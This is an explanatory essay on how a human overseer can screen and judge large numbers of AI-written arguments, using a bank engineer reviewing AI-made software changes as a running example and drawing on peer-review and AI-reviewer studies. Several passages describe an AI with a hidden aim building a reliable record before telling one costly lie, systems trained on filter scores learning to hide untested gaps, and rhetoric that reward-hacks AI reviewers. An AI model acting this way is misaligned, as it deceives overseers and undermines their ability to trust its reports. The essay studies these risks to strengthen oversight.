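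Glöckner found another problem, which would arise even if cases were heard in random order. Favourable rulings take longer than refusals. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases before lunch will mostly be short, and short cases are mostly refusals. When he simulated a judge who never tires but plans ahead in this way, favourable rulings dropped by a similar amount. Fatigue may still have played some part, but we can't tell from the study how much. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou objects in particular to legal writers who cite hungry judges as a reason to bring AI into courts.

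In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) examined 26,501 loan applications at a large bank and found that credit officers approved fewer at midday than early or late in the day. They estimated that the bank would have collected $509,023 more in one month if officers had approved loans at the early-morning rate all day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Fatigue may not explain either pattern, because loan approvals recovered later in the day, when officers should have been more tired, and analysts may start with the companies they know best.

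In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) criticise this literature because researchers usually search existing records and decide afterwards what counts as fatigue. Studies have counted more antibiotic prescriptions, fewer recommendations for surgery and rounder financial forecasts as fatigue, so almost any trend over a day can qualify.

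To avoid this, Andersson and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical telephone line who rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. Calls reach whichever nurse is free, so tired nurses don't get different patients from rested ones. The researchers compared nurses late in a morning shift with nurses who had just started the afternoon shift, during the hours when the shifts overlapped. They also compared calls before and after breaks. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their own most common rating, or to give higher ratings to be safe, but found neither. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

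This is the strongest study of the group, though it measured how the nurses' ratings changed, not whether they were right. A caller also holds a nurse's attention better than page 30 of a proof holds a reader's. Still, an overseer has better reasons to worry about how many arguments she must judge than about whether she judges them before or after lunch.

### Looking for something rare

Even a fresh reader can miss what she is looking for if it rarely turns up. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

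People who seldom find what they are looking for tend to stop searching sooner, and they need more convincing before they say they have found it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

The effect on an overseer depends on which items are rare. Only 20 of the bank's 400 changes are unsafe, so an engineer who reads ten at random each day will see an unsafe one about every second day. She may come to expect every change to be safe, which leads her to accept unsafe ones. When most arguments are unsound, a reader comes to expect that and wrongly rejects some of the sound ones. In the earlier example, 40 sound arguments passed the filter along with 995 unsound ones. If the volunteers' figures carried over, a judge who read everything would miss 12 of the 40, compared with three if sound and unsound arguments had been equally common.

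The results probably don't carry over exactly to reviewers, because the volunteers glanced at pictures, whereas a reviewer may spend hours on a paper. But the effect could be one reason ICLR reviewers gave fewer clear acceptances as the pool grew, since a reviewer who rarely sees an outstanding paper might become slower to recognise one.

Airports counter the problem by inserting images of fake weapons into screeners' work. The bank could plant changes with known faults among those the engineer reads. This would make faults less rare and let the bank measure how often unsound arguments convince her. It would work only if the planted faults resembled the ones that AI systems produce.

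### Lapses of attention in debates

A debate is supposed to make the judge's job easier by having each side point out the other's mistakes, but this only helps if the judge notices. In two experiments, researchers reviewed the debates that human judges had decided incorrectly and recorded what had gone wrong.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters. In both, judges answered a question about a short story they could not read, relying on two debaters who could. The table shows how often each problem appeared among the wrongly decided debates. One debate could have several problems.

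| Problem | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge was inattentive | 38% | 25% |
| Judge ended the debate after one round | 25% | not possible |
| Judge followed a mistaken intuition | 29% | 5% |
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |

The 2023 percentages are based on only about 25 debates, so 38% is nine or ten debates. Judges in that experiment decided 16% of debates wrongly, so inattention contributed to an error in about 6% of all debates. In the 2024 experiment, where judges decided 12% wrongly, the figure was about 3%. In both experiments, the honest debater's weak use of evidence was a more common problem than inattention.

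These lapses are worrying because the judges were not in a hurry. In the 2023 experiment they earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, and the debates averaged about 1,000 words. In the 2024 experiment each judge had four weeks to decide 47 questions, and no transcript was longer than 900 words. If attentive judges overlook a clear argument in a text that short, someone with hundreds of debates waiting will probably overlook more, though neither experiment varied the judges' workload to test this.

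A long queue would tempt a judge to end debates early. Michael and colleagues gave their judges a mild version of that temptation by deducting 0.05 points for each additional round. An average round improved a judge's score by 0.09 points before the deduction, so continuing was usually worthwhile, but some judges stopped before either debater had answered the other. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round after the first, and another whenever a judge has just changed her mind. Khan and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing every debate at three rounds.

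### Does an AI judge tire?

An AI judge doesn't get tired. The bank can start a fresh copy of the model for each of the 400 changes, and the last copy will be in the same state as the first. A copy that is given only one argument can't get used to finding nothing, although its training or instructions might bias it toward a certain answer.

An AI judge's accuracy can suffer when a single input is long. In the 2024 debates, the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate when a debate went beyond two rounds, while the stronger GPT-4-Turbo did not. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found that 18 newer models became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy fell even when a model could locate all the relevant evidence and the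 extra text was only blank space. Current models can probably read more before their accuracy drops, but these results are a reason to give an AI judge one argument at a time instead of putting all the submissions in a single prompt.

The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Khan and colleagues showed AI judges the same debate twice with the two answers swapped, the judges sometimes changed their verdict, GPT-3.5-Turbo most often. GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident even when it had reversed itself, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether the order had swayed it. Human judges showed little sign of this bias in debates.

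An overseer can catch many of these reversals by running every debate in both orders and treating a split verdict as undecided. A majority vote also helps with errors that vary from one run to the next. Three votes cut GPT-4-Turbo's errors in debates by 19%, and further votes did not help. Three votes in each order would mean reading every debate six times. A bank could easily pay for a cheap model to do that, but its engineer could never read that much herself.

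## Should it matter who, or what, made the argument?

An overseer who has no time to read an argument can still look at who wrote it. Reviewers do this too, and researchers have measured how much the author's identity sways them, mostly by comparing two forms of review. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors don't know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither knows who the other is.

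### One paper, different names

The cleanest experiment used a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes how a journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review it. (Smith and Inoua were also among the six people who ran the experiment.) Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw neither. The table covers the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not have affected who agreed to review.

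| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions, although the data and conclusions were identical. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed the paper was good because Smith's earlier work was. They doubt that personal loyalty explains much, since few reviewers could have known Smith and the reviews were anonymous.

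Other reviewers had seen an author's name in the invitation. Those who agreed to review after seeing Inoua's name were less harsh, and their judgments did not differ significantly from those in anonymous review. The penalty for being unknown is therefore less certain than the bonus for being famous. Few authors are as famous as Smith, so the bonus is probably smaller for most.

Kanu Okike and colleagues found a smaller bonus for prestigious authors at an orthopaedics journal, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). They had 119 reviewers assess a fabricated manuscript, supposedly by two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. Seeing the names did not change how many errors reviewers caught. Both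 groups found, on average, fewer than one of the five subtle errors planted in the manuscript, as Okike said in Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016). Okike also noted that several randomised studies from the 1990s had found no such bias.

### Names on real submissions

A single manuscript might be unusual, so experiments on many submissions also help. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran one at a conference on web search and data mining. They assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. They used the blinded reviewers' scores to measure each paper's quality, then estimated how much the names changed the other reviewers' recommendations after accounting for quality.

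A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63, an author from a top university by 1.58 and one from a top company by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have had a 30% chance, a famous author would raise that chance to 41% and an author from a top company to 47%.

The names also affected which papers people wanted to read. Reviewers at this conference bid for papers before the organisers assign them. Those who saw names bid for 22% fewer papers and slightly favoured those from top universities and companies.

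Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a weakness in the analysis. Suppose papers from top universities really are better on average. Scores from two blinded reviewers measure quality only roughly, so the university's name still helps predict quality that the scores missed, and the statistical test can wrongly count this as bias. In simulations with no bias, the test could indicate bias half the time or more, when it should have done so at most 5% of the time. Stelmakh and colleagues did not try to show that the original finding was false. Their objection doesn't affect the experiment with Smith and Inoua, because everyone there judged the same text.

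The journal *Functional Ecology* avoided much of the problem from 2019 to 2022 by having all authors submit anonymous manuscripts, then adding the authors' details to a randomly chosen half. According to *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (2022), papers did worse on average without names. Papers whose first authors lived in richer countries, or countries with better English, did much better than others when reviewers saw names, but about equally well when they didn't. Hiding names had no effect on differences between men and women.

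*Editors Are Biased Too* (2024) reanalysed the trial and found that editors also tended to favour high-scoring manuscripts whose first author was a man from a highly developed country, even after allowing for reviewers' bias and manuscript quality. An overseer who hides names from her first filter but looks at them when making the final decision could bring the bias back.

Optional anonymity probably wouldn't help much, because the authors who gain most from being known are the least likely to choose it. The journal's owner decided to make anonymity compulsory across its journals, according to the British Ecological Society's *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds three-year trial*.

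### The experiment everyone cites

The most famous study is also one of the hardest to interpret. In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by psychologists at prestigious American departments and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised a resubmission. Nine articles went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often citing "serious methodological flaws".

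Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any articles under prestigious names for comparison, so their result could reflect bias or ordinary inconsistency. Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, pointed out that one acceptance in nine does not differ significantly from the journals' usual rate of about 20%. If each article had a 20% chance of acceptance, there would be a 44% chance that the journals accepted at most one of the nine.

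But that calculation assumes that an earlier acceptance tells us nothing about an article's chances. At NeurIPS, a second committee accepted about half of the papers the first had accepted. If each resubmitted article had a 50% chance, so few acceptances would happen only 2% of the time. Armstrong himself thought bias was the better explanation. He noticed that the one accepted article had supposedly come from the University of North Dakota, which colleagues rated the most prestigious of six institutions on the list. But another article with the same affiliation was rejected. Bias and inconsistency probably both contributed, and nine articles are too few to say how much each did.

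### Bias in AI reviewers

AI models learn from text that people wrote, so they might pick up people's respect for famous names. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, changing one detail about the author at a time and keeping the paper itself the same.

The comparisons used eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones. Most pairs of ratings were the same, but when they differed, every model favoured the highly ranked universities more often. The largest gap was for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small Google model. Among papers the conference accepted, the model gave the higher rating to the highly ranked university in 25% of comparisons and to the lower-ranked one in 7%. One review included the remark "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign."

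All nine models also rated a paper higher more often when its author had 100 publications at top venues than when the author had none, and they rarely did the reverse. Most favoured a senior researcher over an undergraduate. Gender had smaller effects, and their direction varied by model.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each before it output one. This average can change even when the output rating does not. For Llama 3.1 70B, the final ratings of accepted papers tied 97% of the time, but the weighted average favoured the highly ranked university in 57% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 28%. These comparisons counted differences as small as a hundredth of a point, so the percentages show the direction of the bias but not its size. Still, if a bank ranked 400 changes by such fine-grained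 scores and its engineer read only the top ten, the author's name could determine which of several nearly equal changes the engineer saw.

These models are old and weak by current standards, and newer ones may be less biased. Deleting the author's name before the model reads the text is an easy remedy, but it leaves the author's style in place. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models reading anonymous papers still rewarded confident wording, and it cites earlier work in which AI judges preferred text from their own model family. Removing names doesn't reliably hide human authors either. Tomkins and colleagues describe software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for very prolific authors.

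### When an author's record should count

An author's name can be evidence of an argument's quality, although experiments that keep the text fixed count any effect of the name as bias. *Factors affecting time to publication in information science* recounts the sociologist Robert Merton's argument that the work of outstanding scientists comes with some validation, because other people have already judged their past work. Card and DellaVigna found support for this in economics, where prolific authors' desk-rejected papers drew more citations than newcomers' reviewed papers. An author's record is also easy to look up, and it may be the best information available when nobody can read the argument.

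The opposing view is that once readers have examined an argument, they should judge it only on its content. The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* illustrates this with a man called Arthur. When a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising assertion about rocks, Arthur believes the geologist because he has nothing else to go on. But if two people explain the reasoning behind their surprising claims about physics, he can compare the explanations. One fact "screens off" another if, once you know the first, the second tells you nothing more. If Arthur has fully verified an explanation, knowing who gave it should not change his mind.

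Both views follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose 80% of an established author's arguments are sound, and 20% of a newcomer's are. The overseer reads one argument from each and finds both convincing. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a sound argument is to convince her than an unsound one.

| Likelihood ratio of her reading | Chance the established author's argument is sound | Chance the newcomer's argument is sound |
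| --- | --- | --- |
| She does not read them | 80% | 20% |
| 1.125 | 82% | 22% |
| 3 | 92% | 43% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 96% |

With a ratio of 1.125, as in the earlier example of very persuasive unsound arguments, reading barely helps, and the reader's judgment still depends almost entirely on the author's record. With a ratio of 100, the record hardly matters. It stops mattering completely only if the reader can check every step and so would reject every unsound argument.

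Few readers can check every step of an argument. A proof-checking program can verify each line of a formal proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote it. But the reviewer of an experimental paper can't see whether the experiment took place, or whether the authors left out contrary results. If a scientist has invented data before, even a careful reader should have some doubts about the next paper. The orthopaedics reviewers missed more than four of the five planted errors on average, so it was not foolish for them to give some weight to the authors' names.

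People still dispute how much weight reviewers should give to an author's name. In the experiment with Smith and Inoua, the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection were more than six times higher when the paper carried Inoua's name than when it carried Smith's. That difference looks too large for reviewers who had read the whole paper, but the experiment can't prove this because nobody knows how good the paper really was.

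An author's record can also be misleading if the judges saw the author's name. If fame helped an author get ten mediocre papers accepted, those acceptances make the eleventh look more promising.

If an overseer skips newcomers because they have no record, they never get one, even if their work is excellent. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles at 71 computing conferences. After accounting for each conference's size, age and reputation, it found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles when reviewers could see authors' names. The conferences chose their own form of review, so other differences between them may explain part of this. An overseer can reduce the harm by reading a few randomly chosen arguments from unknown authors, as long as it isn't too easy to create a new author identity.

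### Keeping records on AI systems

In a debate, the two sides are often copies of the same model. One copy may argue that the bank's software change is safe and the other that it will lose payments, but both have the same track record, which gives the judge no reason to favour either. The track record is also of little use in consultancy if someone has told the model which answer to defend. A model that is right 95% of the time when it chooses its own answer can still be wrong every time someone assigns it a wrong one.

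Anyone running an AI system can escape a bad record in seconds by starting a new copy under a new name, which a scientist caught cheating can't easily do. Suppose the engineer reserves one of her ten daily readings for systems without a record. If she picks at random among 99 new names registered by one operator and one real newcomer, the newcomer will wait about 50 days on average, and longer if the operator keeps registering names. Preprint servers use identity and endorsement rules to make new names harder to obtain. The engineer could also attach each record to the underlying model or the company that runs it, since both are harder to replace than a name. But further training or different instructions can change how the model behaves and make its old record out of date.

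An author can also sacrifice a good record to get a lie believed. Reputation keeps people honest partly because they have something to lose. If *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the value of the reputation at stake, a purely selfish author gains by lying whenever the lie is worth more than *pL*. Small lies are then seldom worthwhile, but a big enough one may be. An AI system with a hidden aim could be right about page layouts 3,000 times and then lie once about where a payment goes. The risk to its reputation may also deter it less than it would deter a person.

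Random checks can't rule out deliberate deception. If the engineer checks 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the system is wrong less than about 1% of the time. But that rate is an average across all its claims, and a deceptive system would choose which claim to lie about.

A reader could make a model's track record more informative by dividing it by type of claim. Suppose 1,960 of a model's 2,000 checked claims were right, which is 98%. Of those 2,000 claims, 1,900 were about page layout, and 1,890 of them were right. The other 100 were about payments, and only 70 of them were right. The model is unreliable on payments, but the overall figure doesn't show this. Dividing the record also leaves fewer checked claims of each type. With 100 checks, the true rate for payments could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. The model may also have some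 influence over how its claims are classified.

The engineer could instead require the model to break each argument into sub-claims, and keep a record of the ones she checks. This produces evidence faster, because one step takes less time to check than a whole argument, and it shows which kinds of step tend to fail. But a good record on sub-claims can make whole arguments look more reliable than they are. If 97% of sub-claims are right, errors are independent, and a conclusion depends on ten sub-claims, the chance that all ten are right is only 74%.

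The engineer should wait until the model has committed to all its sub-claims before choosing which to check, and she should choose partly at random. Otherwise, the model could put its weakest step where she seldom looks. If one of ten sub-claims is false and she checks two at random, she has a 20% chance of picking the false one. That is too low to rely on for one important argument, but over many arguments it would expose a model that regularly made false claims.

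A model's overall record is therefore most useful for deciding what to read when there is nothing better. Records by type and by sub-claim are better for deciding what to believe. None of these records can replace checking a rare claim when the stakes are very high.

### Is AI authorship a reason to skip a text?

Readers of online forums now argue about whether to stop reading once a text appears to be AI-written. Those who say yes point out that a long, well-organised essay used to show that somebody had spent time on it and probably knew something about the subject, while poor spelling and muddled paragraphs made bad work easy to spot. AI fixes those faults without improving the ideas as much, so a reader has to read further before finding out that a text is worthless. With thousands of other things to read, it can make sense to skip text that appears to be AI-written.

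Their opponents answer that AI also helps people who have good ideas but little time or weak English, and that a rule against AI-written text discards their work along with the rubbish. The rule also favors authors who hide their use of AI over those who admit it. As more good authors use AI, readers can infer less about a text's quality from the fact that AI was involved, so they have less reason to skip it.

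Many on both sides accept that AI authorship can help readers decide what to read. They disagree more sharply about whether it should still count after they have read the argument. Some call it prejudice to judge the same flaw more harshly because a machine wrote the text. Others argue that AI models invent facts, and that their arguments can be more convincing than the evidence justifies. They also say that when a knowledgeable person leaves a small gap in an argument, a reader can often assume the person has thought about it and could fill it, but that this assumption is much less safe with AI.

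As with reputation, the answer depends on what the reader has checked for herself. If she has checked a calculation line by line, it doesn't matter that an AI wrote it. If she hasn't checked whether the sources exist, or is relying on the author to have considered the obvious objections, it matters how often that kind of author gets those things wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues found that training for persuasion reduced accuracy, which is a reason for extra doubt, though mainly about systems whose training rewards being convincing.

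AI systems wrote all 400 changes, so knowing that a change is AI-written can't help the bank's engineer choose which to read. She would learn more from knowing which system wrote each change, what that system was rewarded for in training, and how often its claims about payments had proved correct when checked.

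## Can an AI judge do the first sift?

An AI filter is easy to build. Someone prompts a language model to act as a reviewer, usually with a rubric that lists the qualities to assess and describes what earns a high or low mark. The model reads each submission and gives it a score. The overseer picks a threshold, reads only the submissions that meet it and makes the final decision on each of those herself.

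Conferences have started to use AI for the first sift. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICLR used language models to screen papers before review for its 2026 conference, and that conferences rarely disclose such screening.

### How well the scores match human decisions

Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, tested a tool called AIPR on 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 150, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 50 for oral presentation, which few papers receive. Georgantas has a stake in the result, having founded the company that sells AIPR and still running it, but fixed the hypotheses before comparing scores with decisions and released the data. ICLR announced its decisions after the training data for AIPR's model ended, so the model can't have memorised them.

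AIPR prompts an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to mark each paper on novelty, rigour, applicability, clarity and citations, then combines the marks into a score out of 100. The scores had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82, which means a randomly chosen accepted paper had an 82% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

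ICLR had rejected 90% of the papers in the lowest-scoring fifth and accepted about 3% of that fifth as orals. The table shows what would have happened if ICLR had filtered papers by this score, calculated from the results for each fifth.

| Discard papers scoring below | Share of rejected papers removed | Share of accepted papers lost | Share of orals lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 35% | 4% | 4% |
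| 67 | 62% | 12% | 8% |
| 70 | 79% | 33% | 26% |
| 72 | 90% | 54% | 44% |

The lowest threshold removes a third of the weak papers and few of the strong ones, but that doesn't help much when there are thousands of arguments. With 50 sound arguments among 10,000, the overseer would still have nearly 6,500 to read. The imaginary filter in the earlier example stopped 90% of unsound arguments and lost 20% of sound ones. To stop 90%, this filter would have to lose more than half of the sound ones.

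The right threshold is also hard to know in advance. Georgantas had planned to try a threshold of 60, but a version of AIPR that used the stronger GPT-5.4 scored nearly every paper above that, so the threshold did barely better than chance.

Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 a one-paragraph prompt asking how good each paper was, from 0 to 100. On the 100 papers that both methods scored, the short prompt had an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.87 for AIPR, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). AIPR's scores varied less when rescoring the same paper, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points, against 2.8 for the short prompt. So an overseer can write a fairly good filter in a minute, and an author can do the same to learn roughly how the filter will score a paper.

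The errors that matter most to an overseer are high scores for weak papers. Some of these papers had defects the model couldn't have detected, because it couldn't rerun the experiment or work through the proof again. Others were competent, but reviewers thought they contributed little.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) is less encouraging. It had six models rate 984 papers on language technology from 1 to 5. Even with each model's best prompt, only two came closer to the human scores, on average, than a rule that gives every paper 2.5. Some models scored papers too high, which a higher threshold would fix. But the correlations with human scores were also low, between 0.29 and 0.39 with the best prompts, even though Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score. A good result with one model, prompt and conference may not carry over to others.

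Human decisions are also a poor standard for testing an AI judge. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021, so even a perfect judge of quality would often disagree with the recorded decision. Sharing the reviewers' prejudices would also raise a model's AUROC.

### Trials at conferences

The largest trial took place at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that in less than a day, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review, for under a dollar each. The reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and every paper kept its human reviewers, so the AI didn't filter the papers.

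In 5,834 survey responses, authors, reviewers and organisers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and put too much emphasis on minor issues more often. About 49% of the reviewers and organisers agreed that the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. People chose whether to answer, so the responses may not be typical.

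Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant errors in published papers, one at a time, and checked whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The system caught 64% of 783 errors, while the underlying model caught 43% when given a single prompt. The system caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those about significance. The test didn't count false alarms, and a filter that raises many would discard a lot of good work.

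So careful engineering made much more difference to finding specific errors than to AIPR's scores. Specific errors are also more useful to the bank's engineer than scores are. If a model reports that a change charges a customer twice when the network drops, she can test that in minutes, but a score of 61 out of 100 gives her nothing to test.

ICLR tried a more modest use of AI in 2025. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly chose about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews and had an AI system suggest to reviewers how to improve them. The system looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered and rude remarks. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and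 preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, although these pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

The suggestions had no clear effect on which papers ICLR accepted. It accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI can help people write clearer reviews, but little evidence about whether AI can decide which papers deserve a review. Reviewers who revised also spent more time on each paper, when an overloaded overseer needs to spend less.

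### A preference for confident writing

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers respond to how confident a paper sounds. They took 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one twice. The confident version used more words such as "clearly", and the cautious version used more hedges such as "may" and "appears". They told the model to keep the claims, evidence and length the same.

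Six AI reviewers then rated each version separately from 1 to 10. The last two columns count a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
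| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma3 | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All the other pairs tied. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL hardly ever changed a decision because they gave nearly every paper a rating far above 4.5. Rewriting papers to sound more or less like the work of a native English speaker had little effect on any of the six.

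The rewrites may not have preserved the content perfectly. Automatic measures of similarity in meaning were 0.998 or above, where 1 is identical. A stricter check of factual consistency gave 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones, though the cautious score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedging and boosting words. Hedges are arguably part of the content too, since saying that a method "may" work is a weaker claim than saying that it does, but both versions contained the same evidence.

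The effect seems to be mainly a penalty for caution. All six models rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma3 rated the confident versions significantly above them. The originals already sounded fairly confident, with 1.5 hedges per thousand words against 13.6 in the cautious versions. An author who writes like a typical machine-learning researcher therefore has little to gain from sounding more confident.

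The penalty is a bigger problem for someone overseeing AI systems, because she wants them to report their doubts. If a filter ranks the bank's 400 changes, a system that reports it couldn't test one payment route may rank below a system that also didn't test it but didn't mention this. If the bank also trains its systems on the filter's scores, they will learn not to report such gaps.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured confident versions by the widest ratio, almost seven to one. It also agreed with human reviewers more than the other five models did. A bank that chose its filter by agreement with past decisions would therefore have picked the model that most favoured confident versions.

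An argument's subject, as well as its wording, can unfairly lower its score. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers gave persistently low scores to papers about failures, risks and limitations, even when human experts had rated those papers about as highly as others. A filter with this bias could discard the rare warning about a faulty payment routine.

### When authors write for the filter

Georgantas tested AIPR on papers whose authors had no reason to write for a high AIPR score. In such papers, good work tends to come with outward signs, such as thorough comparisons and a well-organised argument. A model can score these papers accurately by detecting the signs, even if it can't follow the reasoning. Once authors know that a score decides who gets read, they can add the signs without doing the work. The signs then stop indicating quality, and the AUROC from the old papers no longer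 shows how well the filter works.

Rewriting a paper to raise its AI score is cheap. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite 60 ICLR papers, giving it an AI review of each. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, the rewrites raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale and cost about 25 cents per paper. Most changes were to style, but some added interpretations that the results didn't support.

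Hatzel and colleagues thought those prompts might have encouraged more than cosmetic changes, so they ran a stricter test that allowed only cosmetic edits and repeated the cycle of review and revision ten times. The score rose for 36% of the 984 papers, which suggests that such edits give an author some advantage, but not a reliable one.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers to test which rhetorical changes raise AI reviewers' scores. Emphasising favourable comparisons more and claiming novelty more boldly had the largest effects. Emphasising comparisons raised scores by up to 0.93 points, but the gain depended heavily on which models did the rewriting and reviewing, and it shrank after the second round of rewriting. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently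 make them less sensitive to rhetoric.

A rising score can also mean that the work got better. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes an AI system that runs new experiments in response to AI reviews. Its revisions raised the average score of human-written papers from 5.37 to 6.53, and a different AI reviewer also scored the revised papers higher. This is evidence that the papers improved, though the second reviewer may share the first one's weaknesses.

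Authors can also gain from luck if they get enough attempts. Suppose an author has a model write 1,000 versions of one argument, all with the same content. The filter gives each version the score its content deserves plus random noise that follows a bell curve and is independent between versions. The author scores all 1,000 with a copy of the filter and submits the best. On average, that version scores about 3.2 standard deviations of the noise above what its content deserves, though the argument is no better. The gain would be about 1.5 standard deviations with ten versions and 4.9 with a million.

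If an unsound argument deserves a score two standard deviations below the threshold, a single version has about a 2% chance of passing. With 1,000 versions, at least one will almost certainly pass.

The size of the gain depends on how noisy the filter is. The short prompt's noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so a gain of 3.2 standard deviations is about nine points. On AIPR's scale, that is the distance from the top of the lowest-scoring fifth to the bottom of the highest-scoring fifth. AIPR's noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the gain is only about two points.

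Those figures measure how much the score changes when the model rereads the same text. The bank could remove that kind of luck by scoring the winning version again. But some of the noise may come from phrases that happen to raise the score every time the model reads them, and the author keeps that part of the gain when the same model rescores the text.

In practice, versions of one argument resemble each other, so their noise won't be fully independent. If the correlation between any two versions is *r*, the expected gain falls from 3.2 standard deviations to

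3.2 × √(1 − *r*).

Noise that all the versions share raises or lowers them together, so picking the best one gains nothing from it. The best of 1,000 versions gains 2.3 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.5, but only 1.0 when it is 0.9.

But correlated errors are worse for the overseer when they come from something the author can control. If the filter always overrates confident wording, the author doesn't need 1,000 attempts, because every version can be confident. The overseer can't fix this by scoring the text many times and averaging, since the error is the same each time. An AI system trained on the filter's scores would find such errors without anyone looking for them. The gain could then be well over 3.2 standard deviations, because the system would write higher-scoring text rather than pick the luckiest of 1,000 similar versions.

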